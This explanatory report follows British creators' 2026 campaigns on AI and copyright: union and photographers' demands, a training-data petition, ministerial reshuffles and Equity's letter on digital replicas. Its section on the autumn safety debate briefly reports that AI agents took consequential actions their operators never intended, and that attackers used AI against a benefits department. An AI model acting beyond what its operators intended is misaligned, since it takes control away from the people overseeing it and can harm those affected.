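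### Isabelle Doran's requests

The meeting took place in a packed Committee Room 12. The invitation, NUJ London Freelance Branch's *The impact of AI on journalists and journalism*, said the meeting would explore "the next stage in our response". In a survey, 58 per cent of respondents had lost some work to AI images, but the invitation told members that photographers had lost 58 per cent of their work.

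McDonnell, secretary of the NUJ's parliamentary group, hosted the meeting and wanted everyone to leave with a clear strategy for getting legislation. He had been going to debates on the subject for a year or two. Isabelle Doran of the Association of Photographers then explained what she wanted the law to do.

Doran asked for statutory compensation for creators whose work had been used by overseas AI services. A photographer would not have to prove, as Getty had to, that the copying happened in Britain. She did not explain how to calculate the payments or collect them from foreign companies. She reported that 98 per cent of her members wanted compensation for past infringements, although most had no interest in selling licences.

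She also wanted developers to keep traceable records of their training material so that creators could take them to court. She said food companies can trace their ingredients through complicated global supply chains, so AI companies should be able to do the same. The comparison works for datasets, which developers can document, but it works less well for a generated picture of a tiger, for example, because nobody can list the photographs that went into it.

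Doran gave the example of the animal photographer Tim Flach, who had spent £100,000 of his own money on a recent book of cat photographs. She told the meeting that anyone could type "tiger by Tim Flach" into an image generator and get a picture that people could not tell from one of his. Disclosure might prove that a developer had trained on his work, but it wouldn't stop customers from ordering imitations.

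A personality right might protect an artist's style if Parliament made it broad enough. Doran asked for such a right with an exemption for the press. Journalists and news photographers would need the exemption because a politician could otherwise try to use the right to suppress an embarrassing picture.

Finally, she asked for labels on AI-generated images and text. Devlin described the alternative, a "human-authored" stamp for books that the Society of Authors was trying to introduce. Sarah Hall's novel *Helm* had carried a similar mark, which Devlin thought readers trusted only because they trusted its publisher, Faber and Faber. Doran supported the idea for books but pointed out that a photographer in a war zone may take thousands of pictures. She wanted AI companies to do the labelling.

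### Laura Davison's programme

Laura Davison, the NUJ's general secretary, spoke about newsrooms that already use AI. The regional publisher Newsquest had stopped advertising for "AI-assisted" reporters because it now expects all its reporters to use the technology. In Birmingham, a reporter for the newspaper group Reach was using a translation app to interview residents who don't speak English. Davison approved of some of these uses but feared that employers would also use AI to cut staff and increase everyone else's workload.

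Her union's main demands were:

- an opt-in that individual journalists can revoke, including when their work is part of a collective licence
- disclosure of training data, the design of algorithms and their output
- compulsory labelling of AI-generated journalism across the industry
- a 6 per cent windfall tax on the largest technology companies, and a continuing digital tax, to pay for journalism
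- enforcement of existing copyright law
- collective agreements on how employers use AI

The right to revoke consent goes further than the opt-in that creators' organisations had demanded in January. It would help a journalist who let a developer train on her work in 2026 and found two years later that the model was competing with her. But, like an opt-out, revoking consent would affect only later models unless the developer retrained the existing one without her work. Developers would probably also pay less for material they might have to give up.

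The tax has a practical advantage over licensing, because if it applied to sales in Britain, companies would owe it wherever they trained their models. Davison did not specify whether the 6 per cent would apply to profits or revenue. A company that makes £10 of profit from every £100 of sales would pay 60p if the tax applied to profits and £6 if it applied to revenue. The money would also go to the news industry as a whole, so the freelances whose articles trained the models might receive none of it. The NUJ had taken a motion on the tax to the congress of the International Federation of Journalists and hoped to win the Trades Union Congress's support in the autumn.

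Several of Davison's demands were aimed at newspapers as much as technology companies. She wanted compulsory labels because employers were reluctant to introduce them voluntarily. She also complained that news companies had sold AI developers access to archives containing work the companies did not entirely own. In 2025 the newspapers had run the creators' campaign on their front pages. Freelances now wanted a share of the newspapers' licensing income, and the NUJ was exploring with the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society how to get it.

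### The argument about strategy

McDonnell wanted Parliament to set basic principles that unions could use in negotiations with employers. He and John Hendy, an employment lawyer who sits in the Lords, were working on proposals for a second Employment Rights Bill. McDonnell hoped to include rules on transparency, on consulting workers about new AI systems and on assessing how those systems would affect jobs.

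Hendy thought the answer was collective bargaining, preferably with one agreement covering a whole industry. When a client dictates the terms, he argued, a freelancer must either let the client take the work for AI or go without work.

Doran doubted that this would help photographers or illustrators, because if her members refused a job together, others who needed the money would take it. Hendy replied that unions had already won agreements for some freelance journalists and for Equity's actors, so nobody should assume that photographers couldn't win them too. His examples are more encouraging for news photographers who work for a few large publishers than for commercial photographers with many unrelated clients.

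The legal status of freelances was another obstacle. McDonnell said the unions had failed to get the definition of "worker" they wanted into the Employment Rights Act, and he planned to try again.

Devlin did not expect regulation soon and thought campaigners should also use the courts and companies' concern for their reputations. She herself had a share in the American class action against Anthropic. McDonnell said MPs were getting "e-mail after e-mail" from constituents about the American data company Palantir, which is some evidence that public pressure can reach them and supports a modest version of IBTimes UK's claim. But Doran warned that MPs also hear constantly about the cost of living, and that many Labour MPs would follow the government's position whatever they thought of it.

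McDonnell left early to vote on nationalising the steel industry. The meeting did not agree on a single strategy, but Pennie Quinton, who chairs the branch, asked for volunteers to write a manifesto.

### We Are Better Than This

Also in June, the children's illustrators Chris Haughton, Momoko Abe, Ged Adamson, Simona Ciraolo and Benji Davies launched We Are Better Than This, a campaign aimed at the general public. They launched it with a short animated film voiced by the actor Miriam Margolyes. Stash's *Standing Up to Creative Theft With We are Better Than This* reported that the Association of Illustrators and the Society of Authors supported the campaign.

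The animation director Joseph Clark worked on the film with Haughton. He told Cowan (2026), in *Joseph Clark on why he's keeping AI out of Oh Studio*, that he thought nobody had yet explained artists' concerns "quickly and accessibly to a broad audience". Clark said the film had a similar reach to an earlier trailer for one of Haughton's books, which had over a million views on Instagram.

Haughton wrote in his launch post, *We Are Better Than This*, that the government was "handing all our work to Big Tech". That was an exaggeration, because ministers had dropped their preference for the opt-out three months earlier, though they had not ruled out other exceptions. Davies was more careful. According to downthetubes' *Children's Authors, Illustrators, rally against AI*, he objected to companies scraping artists' work without permission or payment, but insisted that the campaign was not "anti-technology".

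The campaign hoped to raise an initial £20,000 from the public, and had just under £1,000 when downthetubes reported on the launch. By comparison, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns about advanced AI, planned to spend $100,000 a month on videos and other digital media, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported.

Alongside the viral video, We Are Better Than This asked visitors to its website to sign a parliamentary petition.

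### The petition on training data

Edward Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, had opened on 29 April. It asked the government to make AI developers disclose the copyrighted works they had used to train generative AI, in enough detail for creators to identify their own work, enforce their rights and negotiate licences. A list of websites would not be enough if it didn't show the illustrator in Leeds which of her drawings a company had copied.

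The Creators' Rights Alliance promoted the petition with support from the Society of Authors, the Association of Photographers and the Writers' Guild of Great Britain, according to downthetubes' *New UK petition calls for greater transparency on AI "training data"*.

The government answers petitions that pass 10,000 signatures, and Parliament considers them for debate at 100,000. Around 10 June, Parallel Parliament's *Protect creators' rights* (2026) showed 2,576 signatures and projected a final total of 7,203, which the petition far exceeded.

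| Date in 2026 | Signatures | Average a day since the previous date |
|---|---:|---:|
| 29 April | 0 | – |
| About 10 June | 2,576 | 61 |
| 12 August | At least 10,000 | At least 118 |
| 28 August | 10,463 | No more than 29 |
| 29 October | 14,048 | 58 |

The daily rate of signatures roughly doubled in the weeks after the film's launch. The film probably helped, although the creators' organisations were also promoting the petition. Even if the film prompted every later signature, that would be about 11,500 people, or just over 1 per cent of a million views. Many viewers probably lived abroad, and only British citizens and UK residents can sign.

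Support from organisations seems to have mattered a great deal. Ed Newton-Rex, who organised the silent album and the empty book, had opened a very similar petition in July 2025. It closed six months later with 59 signatures (Newton-Rex, 2025, *Require AI companies to publish their training data*). A petition asking for help for workers displaced by AI closed in January 2026 with 64. But a far more drastic one, to ban using AI to make images, video and audio, had 11,863 while still open (Parallel Parliament, *Mandate AI job impact assessments and transition support for UK workers*).

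The government replied to Phelan's petition on 27 August. It agreed that greater transparency can help copyright owners assert their rights, and repeated its March promise to look at best practice as part of a review of creators' control over their work. Officials were considering what information would be useful to creators and what developers could reasonably provide. The review would also consider the legal duty the petition proposed.

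This was slightly more open than the March report, but the reply set no date for a decision. It also said ministers would change copyright law only if they were confident that the changes would support the creative industries, the AI sector and the wider economy. That condition gives creators some protection against a new exception, but it gives developers the same protection against compulsory disclosure, which they can argue would harm their sector.

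Dids Macdonald, who chairs the designers' group Anti Copying in Design (ACID), called the petition's 10,000 signatures a "massive" milestone but "not enough", according to ACID's *From the Newsdesk*. The final count was 14,048, according to UK Parliament's *Protect creators' rights*. The five organisations behind *Brave New World?* represent more than 80,000 creators, so the petition would have missed the threshold for a debate even if all of them had signed.

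MPs can get a debate without a petition. By early May, a committee of backbenchers had approved a debate on the risks of advanced AI, to be held in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber. Creators' supporters could ask for a debate on disclosure in the same way. But McDonnell had already attended Westminster Hall debates about AI, and they had not produced the commitments he wanted.

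## July to December 2026: campaigners press a new government

Andy Burnham became Britain's prime minister in July 2026. On 22 July he broke up the technology department, and creators had to find out which ministers now dealt with AI and copyright. The department's secretary of state, Liz Kendall, had announced in March that the government no longer preferred an opt-out. She had also promised a consultation on digital replicas, a taskforce on labelling and a review of creators' control over their work. Other departments took over those promises, at least one of which was overdue by October.

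### Who is responsible for AI and copyright?

AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of the government, as did the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. A new AI Taskforce would look for ways to use the technology for growth, prosperity and better public services. The culture department took on telecoms and the government's own digital services, and became the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). The business department gained science and innovation. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) describes these changes in detail and also covers the government's car service, but it does not mention copyright.

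Responsibility for intellectual property seems to have gone to the business department. Chris McDonald became the minister for it, according to World IP Review's *UK appoints ex-engineer as new intellectual property Minister*. In September, McDonald (2026) signed a letter as Minister for Science, Innovation and Investment, a post he held in both the business and health departments. The AI brief went to Kanishka Narayan in the Cabinet Office. World IP Review covered that appointment under the headline *No mention of IP as Narayan becomes UK's first Cabinet-level AI Minister*.

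DCMS kept responsibility for the creative industries, and its *Senior Management Structure (Interim)* (2026) includes a unit called "Creative Industries and AI". But the accompanying list of public bodies leaves out the Intellectual Property Office, which ran the consultation on the four options.

If ministers wanted to make AI developers tell the illustrator in Leeds which of her 300 drawings they had used, their bill would probably need the agreement of McDonald, Narayan and Ian Murray, the creative industries minister at DCMS. McDonald's officials would know the copyright law, Narayan's officials would know the developers, and Murray would speak for illustrators.

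Creators had not done especially well when a technology secretary announced the decisions. They might reasonably prefer to deal with DCMS, which oversees the Arts Council and the British Library. But if DCMS took the lead, it would still have to persuade the Cabinet Office, whose taskforce exists to promote AI.

### Baroness Keeley's appeal for musicians

Baroness Keeley, who chairs the Lords committee that had sided with creators in March, made the first prominent appeal to Burnham. On 17 August, in *Why Andy Burnham needs to offer the music industry protections against AI*, Keeley (2026) addressed him as a keen music fan. She asked him to look at her committee's conclusions if he wanted Britain to produce more bands like those he cherishes, including Oasis, The Smiths and The Stone Roses.

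Keeley thanked Burnham for moving quickly to cut business rates, a property tax, for music venues. The cut helped her case by showing that he would act for music when he could. But a tax cut is much easier than copyright reform, because the Treasury bears the cost and no powerful industry objects. It also helps people who run venues, and a composer who loses advertising work to a song generator may never play in one.

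The evidence she gave Burnham was mostly about the size of the music industry. She wrote that music generates £8 billion for the economy and supports 220,000 jobs. Those figures show how much could be lost, but they don't measure the losses AI has already caused. She also wrote that unlicensed training was "hugely impacting" musicians' ability to make a living. The British surveys of musicians published in January don't quite support that, since they mainly measured fear of future losses. There was better evidence for her complaint that AI-generated material was undercutting paid commissions, at least for photographers and illustrators.

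### Caroline Dinenage's six questions

Dame Caroline Dinenage, a former culture minister who chairs the Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee, had been pressing the government on copyright since the protests of February 2025. In *If authors can't make a living, we will all be poorer* (2026), an interview with the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, she said the "sheer depth and breadth" of creators' concerns had been striking, and that they came from far more people than Elton John and Paul McCartney.

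On 13 October Dinenage sent Murray six questions and asked for answers by the end of the month. The first was which minister and department were in charge of AI and copyright. DCMS had said it would work with other departments on the issue, but almost three months after the reorganisation Dinenage, who chairs the committee that scrutinises DCMS, still couldn't tell who was in charge.

She then asked how DCMS was making sure the government's AI strategy took account of copyright and creators' interests. This followed from her first question, because the strategy now belonged to the Cabinet Office. Her other four questions were about the promises made in March.

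| March promise | Timetable given in March | What Dinenage asked in October |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation on digital replicas | Summer 2026 | When it would open |
| Taskforce on labelling AI output | Interim report in autumn 2026 | What progress ministers had made in setting it up, and whether the report was still on schedule |
| Review of creators' control of their work online | None | When it would come out |
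| Support for independent creators | None | What the government was doing for collective licensing, including for smaller creators |

The clearest missed deadline was for the consultation on digital replicas, which had not opened by the end of summer. The delay matters because a consultation is only the first stage. The one on copyright ran for ten weeks, and ministers then took almost 13 months to announce a position. If a consultation on replicas opened in January 2027 and the process took as long, ministers would decide around April 2028 whether performers should have a new right. Parliament would then have to pass a law to create it.

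**Labelling.** Dinenage's wording suggests that she didn't know whether the taskforce existed. If it didn't, about seven weeks remained to appoint members, hear evidence and write the interim report due by the end of November. This promise mattered less to creators, though, because the taskforce's job was to propose best practice, which AI companies could ignore even if the report arrived on time.

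**Creators' control.** The review had no deadline, but it had become more important since March. The government's August reply to the disclosure petition, published by UK Parliament, had made input transparency part of it, and Dinenage listed standards and technical solutions as part of it too. Artists who wanted to know what a company had copied were therefore waiting for the same review as those who wanted software to stop the copying.

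It is hard to say what would count as keeping the promise on licensing. Ministers had decided in March not to intervene in the licensing market, which left them little to do beyond encouragement. Dinenage asked about collective licensing, but not about the pilot marketplace that the government had wanted to launch by the summer.

Unlike these promises, the March reports had a deadline set by an Act of Parliament, and ministers met it on 18 March. Kendall's later timetable was backed only by her word, and within four months both her department and the prime minister she had served were gone. The two reporting duties looked like a minor concession when peers gave up on disclosure in 2025, but they were worth more than they seemed, and campaigners might do well to ask for another such duty.

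### The autumn's argument about safety

Ministers often talked about AI that autumn, but mostly for reasons other than copyright and jobs. On 7 September, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament about a series of incidents in which AI agents had taken consequential actions that their operators never intended. Jacob Coxon then resigned from Anthropic the same month with a warning about human extinction, which brought the subject to a much larger public. On 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, that the government's "overriding priority" was the safety and security of the British people.

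Byrne's committee began taking evidence on AI safety on 13 October, the day Dinenage wrote to Murray. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained why they had left. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then answered questions, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). In 2025, Google and OpenAI had declined to give MPs evidence about copyright.

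ControlAI had also drafted a bill to prevent the development of superintelligence, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it. It had little chance, since bills from individual MPs very rarely become law, as Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* pointed out.

On 27 November somebody attacked the computer systems of the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. Three days later Burnham appeared for the first time before the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of other Commons committees, including Dinenage. He confirmed that the attackers had used AI. He also said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined (Liaison Committee, *Evidence from the Prime Minister*, 2026).

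Burnham then set out four principles, which he hoped other countries would adopt during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027:

- People must be able to control AI systems and step in when something goes wrong.
- Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks.
- AI must be a force for good, and developers must keep it from bad actors.

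Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and the same day sent the Liaison Committee a two-page letter, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026). The fullest public account of the new policy is the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Its only reference to jobs is Burnham's hope that AI will help "create good jobs", and it contains nothing on creators or copyright.

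The second principle shares only the word "transparency" with what creators had been demanding. Burnham wanted developers to disclose dangers, and a company could do that by promptly reporting every incident without publishing a list of its training data.

### Did fear of extinction crowd out copyright?

AI safety took up much of the prime minister's and Parliament's limited time during the autumn, and creators' supporters worried that copyright would be neglected. Dinenage told Murray that the creative industries must not be "overlooked" as the government developed its AI strategy. The first AI law likely to pass under Burnham was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was even less suited to copyright clauses than the data bill that Baroness Kidron had used in 2025.

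It is hard to blame Coxon for the delay to the replicas consultation, because he resigned in September, when its summer deadline had almost passed. The July reorganisation is a more likely cause. DCMS also had its own officials for the creative industries and AI, separate from the AI Security Institute, which was now in the Cabinet Office. Those officials could have written a consultation paper while their colleagues worked on superintelligence.

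The safety debate may even have helped the campaigners in one respect. In March ministers had worried that strict rules, including on disclosure, might delay AI products or drive them out of Britain. In November Burnham told Byrne that people in the AI labs thought intervention was needed, and that "even they are becoming worried" about the speed of progress (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He suggested that independent experts might work inside the labs. A company that lets an inspector examine its most advanced model will find it harder to argue that disclosing its training data to anyone is unreasonably intrusive.

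That argument has limits. An inspector checking whether a model can design a weapon doesn't need to know whose drawings are in the training set. Developers also have different interests in the two kinds of rule. Safety rules that bind every company equally put a careful developer at little disadvantage to its rivals and may reassure its customers, but a disclosure rule would give copyright owners the evidence to sue.

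Burnham credited his new position to conversations with the labs, the AI Security Institute and other leaders. Creators would need some other way to reach him, and people worried about extinction weren't the only others competing for his attention. On 17 November ten organisations and experts wrote to him about discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge harmful decisions, in a letter republished as Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026). They complained of AI systems that had led to Black people being denied housing and welfare. The signatories didn't mention extinction, copyright or artists' jobs, and no creators' union was among them.

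Dinenage would have recognised the signatories' complaint about the government. Parliament's human rights committee had reported on AI in September, and ministers owed it a response by 14 November, but it had still not arrived on 17 November. Late answers on AI were evidently not limited to copyright, which makes it less likely that anyone had singled out the creative industries for neglect.

The rights groups wanted an AI bill that would put legal duties on everyone from developers to users and create an independent regulator. Creators could gain a lot from such a bill even if its first draft did not cover them, because peers could try to add disclosure rules, as Kidron had tried to do with the data bill. The two campaigns already had a connection, since one signatory came from 5Rights, the children's charity that Kidron founded. They would still have to agree on priorities, because the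 rights groups would have good reason to accept if the government offered to pass the bill quickly without a copyright clause.

### Equity's letter to Lisa Nandy

On 30 November, the day Burnham faced the Liaison Committee, performers used an open letter from Equity to ask Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, for a personality right. The signatories included Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet, Brian Cox and Cate Blanchett. Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026) gave two totals for the signatories, more than 5,000 according to Equity and more than two dozen according to The Guardian. Both could be right if The Guardian counted only the famous ones.

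Equity's ballot on Pact's offer was also due to close that day. A personality right would apply to people and companies that any resulting agreement could not bind.

The signatories asked for a right covering appearance, voice, mannerisms and movement, for politicians and the general public as well as performers. This broad scope was politically sensible because MPs can imagine a fake video of themselves much more easily than losing a voice-over job. It also brought the demand closer to Burnham's fourth principle, about keeping AI from bad actors, than any demand for licences could be. Of creators' demands in late 2026, protection against replicas was probably the most likely to benefit from the general alarm about AI.

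Extending the right to politicians could restrict satire, a problem that a right for actors alone would mostly avoid. Equity's proposal would let people object to replicas made with AI, so human impressionists should be safe. But a satirist who uses AI to put a minister's face in a cartoon might not be safe unless Parliament wrote an exception for parody. Isabelle Doran of the Association of Photographers had asked for a press exemption in June for much the same reason.

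According to the letter to Nandy, "currently, there are no protections in place" against replicas. This is too strong, because performers and celebrities already have some limited rights. Equity made a more careful case in its petition to Nandy, Megaphone UK's *Protect Performers*, which describes the enforcement of existing copyright and data protection law as "completely lacking". Nandy was well placed to receive that complaint because her department had taken over responsibility for the Information Commission, the data protection regulator, in July. However, the regulator answers directly to Parliament, according to the DCMS list.

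Better enforcement would not need a new Act, so it could come sooner than a personality right. It would help most against companies that a British regulator can reach. An anonymous user who clones an actor's voice at home is harder to pursue under any law.

### Could the opt-out come back?

Events in Australia gave creators another reason to want firm commitments from Burnham. Australia's government had gone further than Britain's by ruling out a broad copyright exception for AI training, but in October 2026 a plan for an opt-out leaked, and artists there again had such a proposal to oppose. Although the leaked plan was not a decision, it suggests that officials can return to an idea after a government has publicly rejected it.

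Britain's government had never rejected the opt-out that clearly. Its August reply to the disclosure petition left open any change to copyright law that would support creators, the AI sector and the wider economy. A minister who believed an opt-out would do this could propose it again without breaking a promise.
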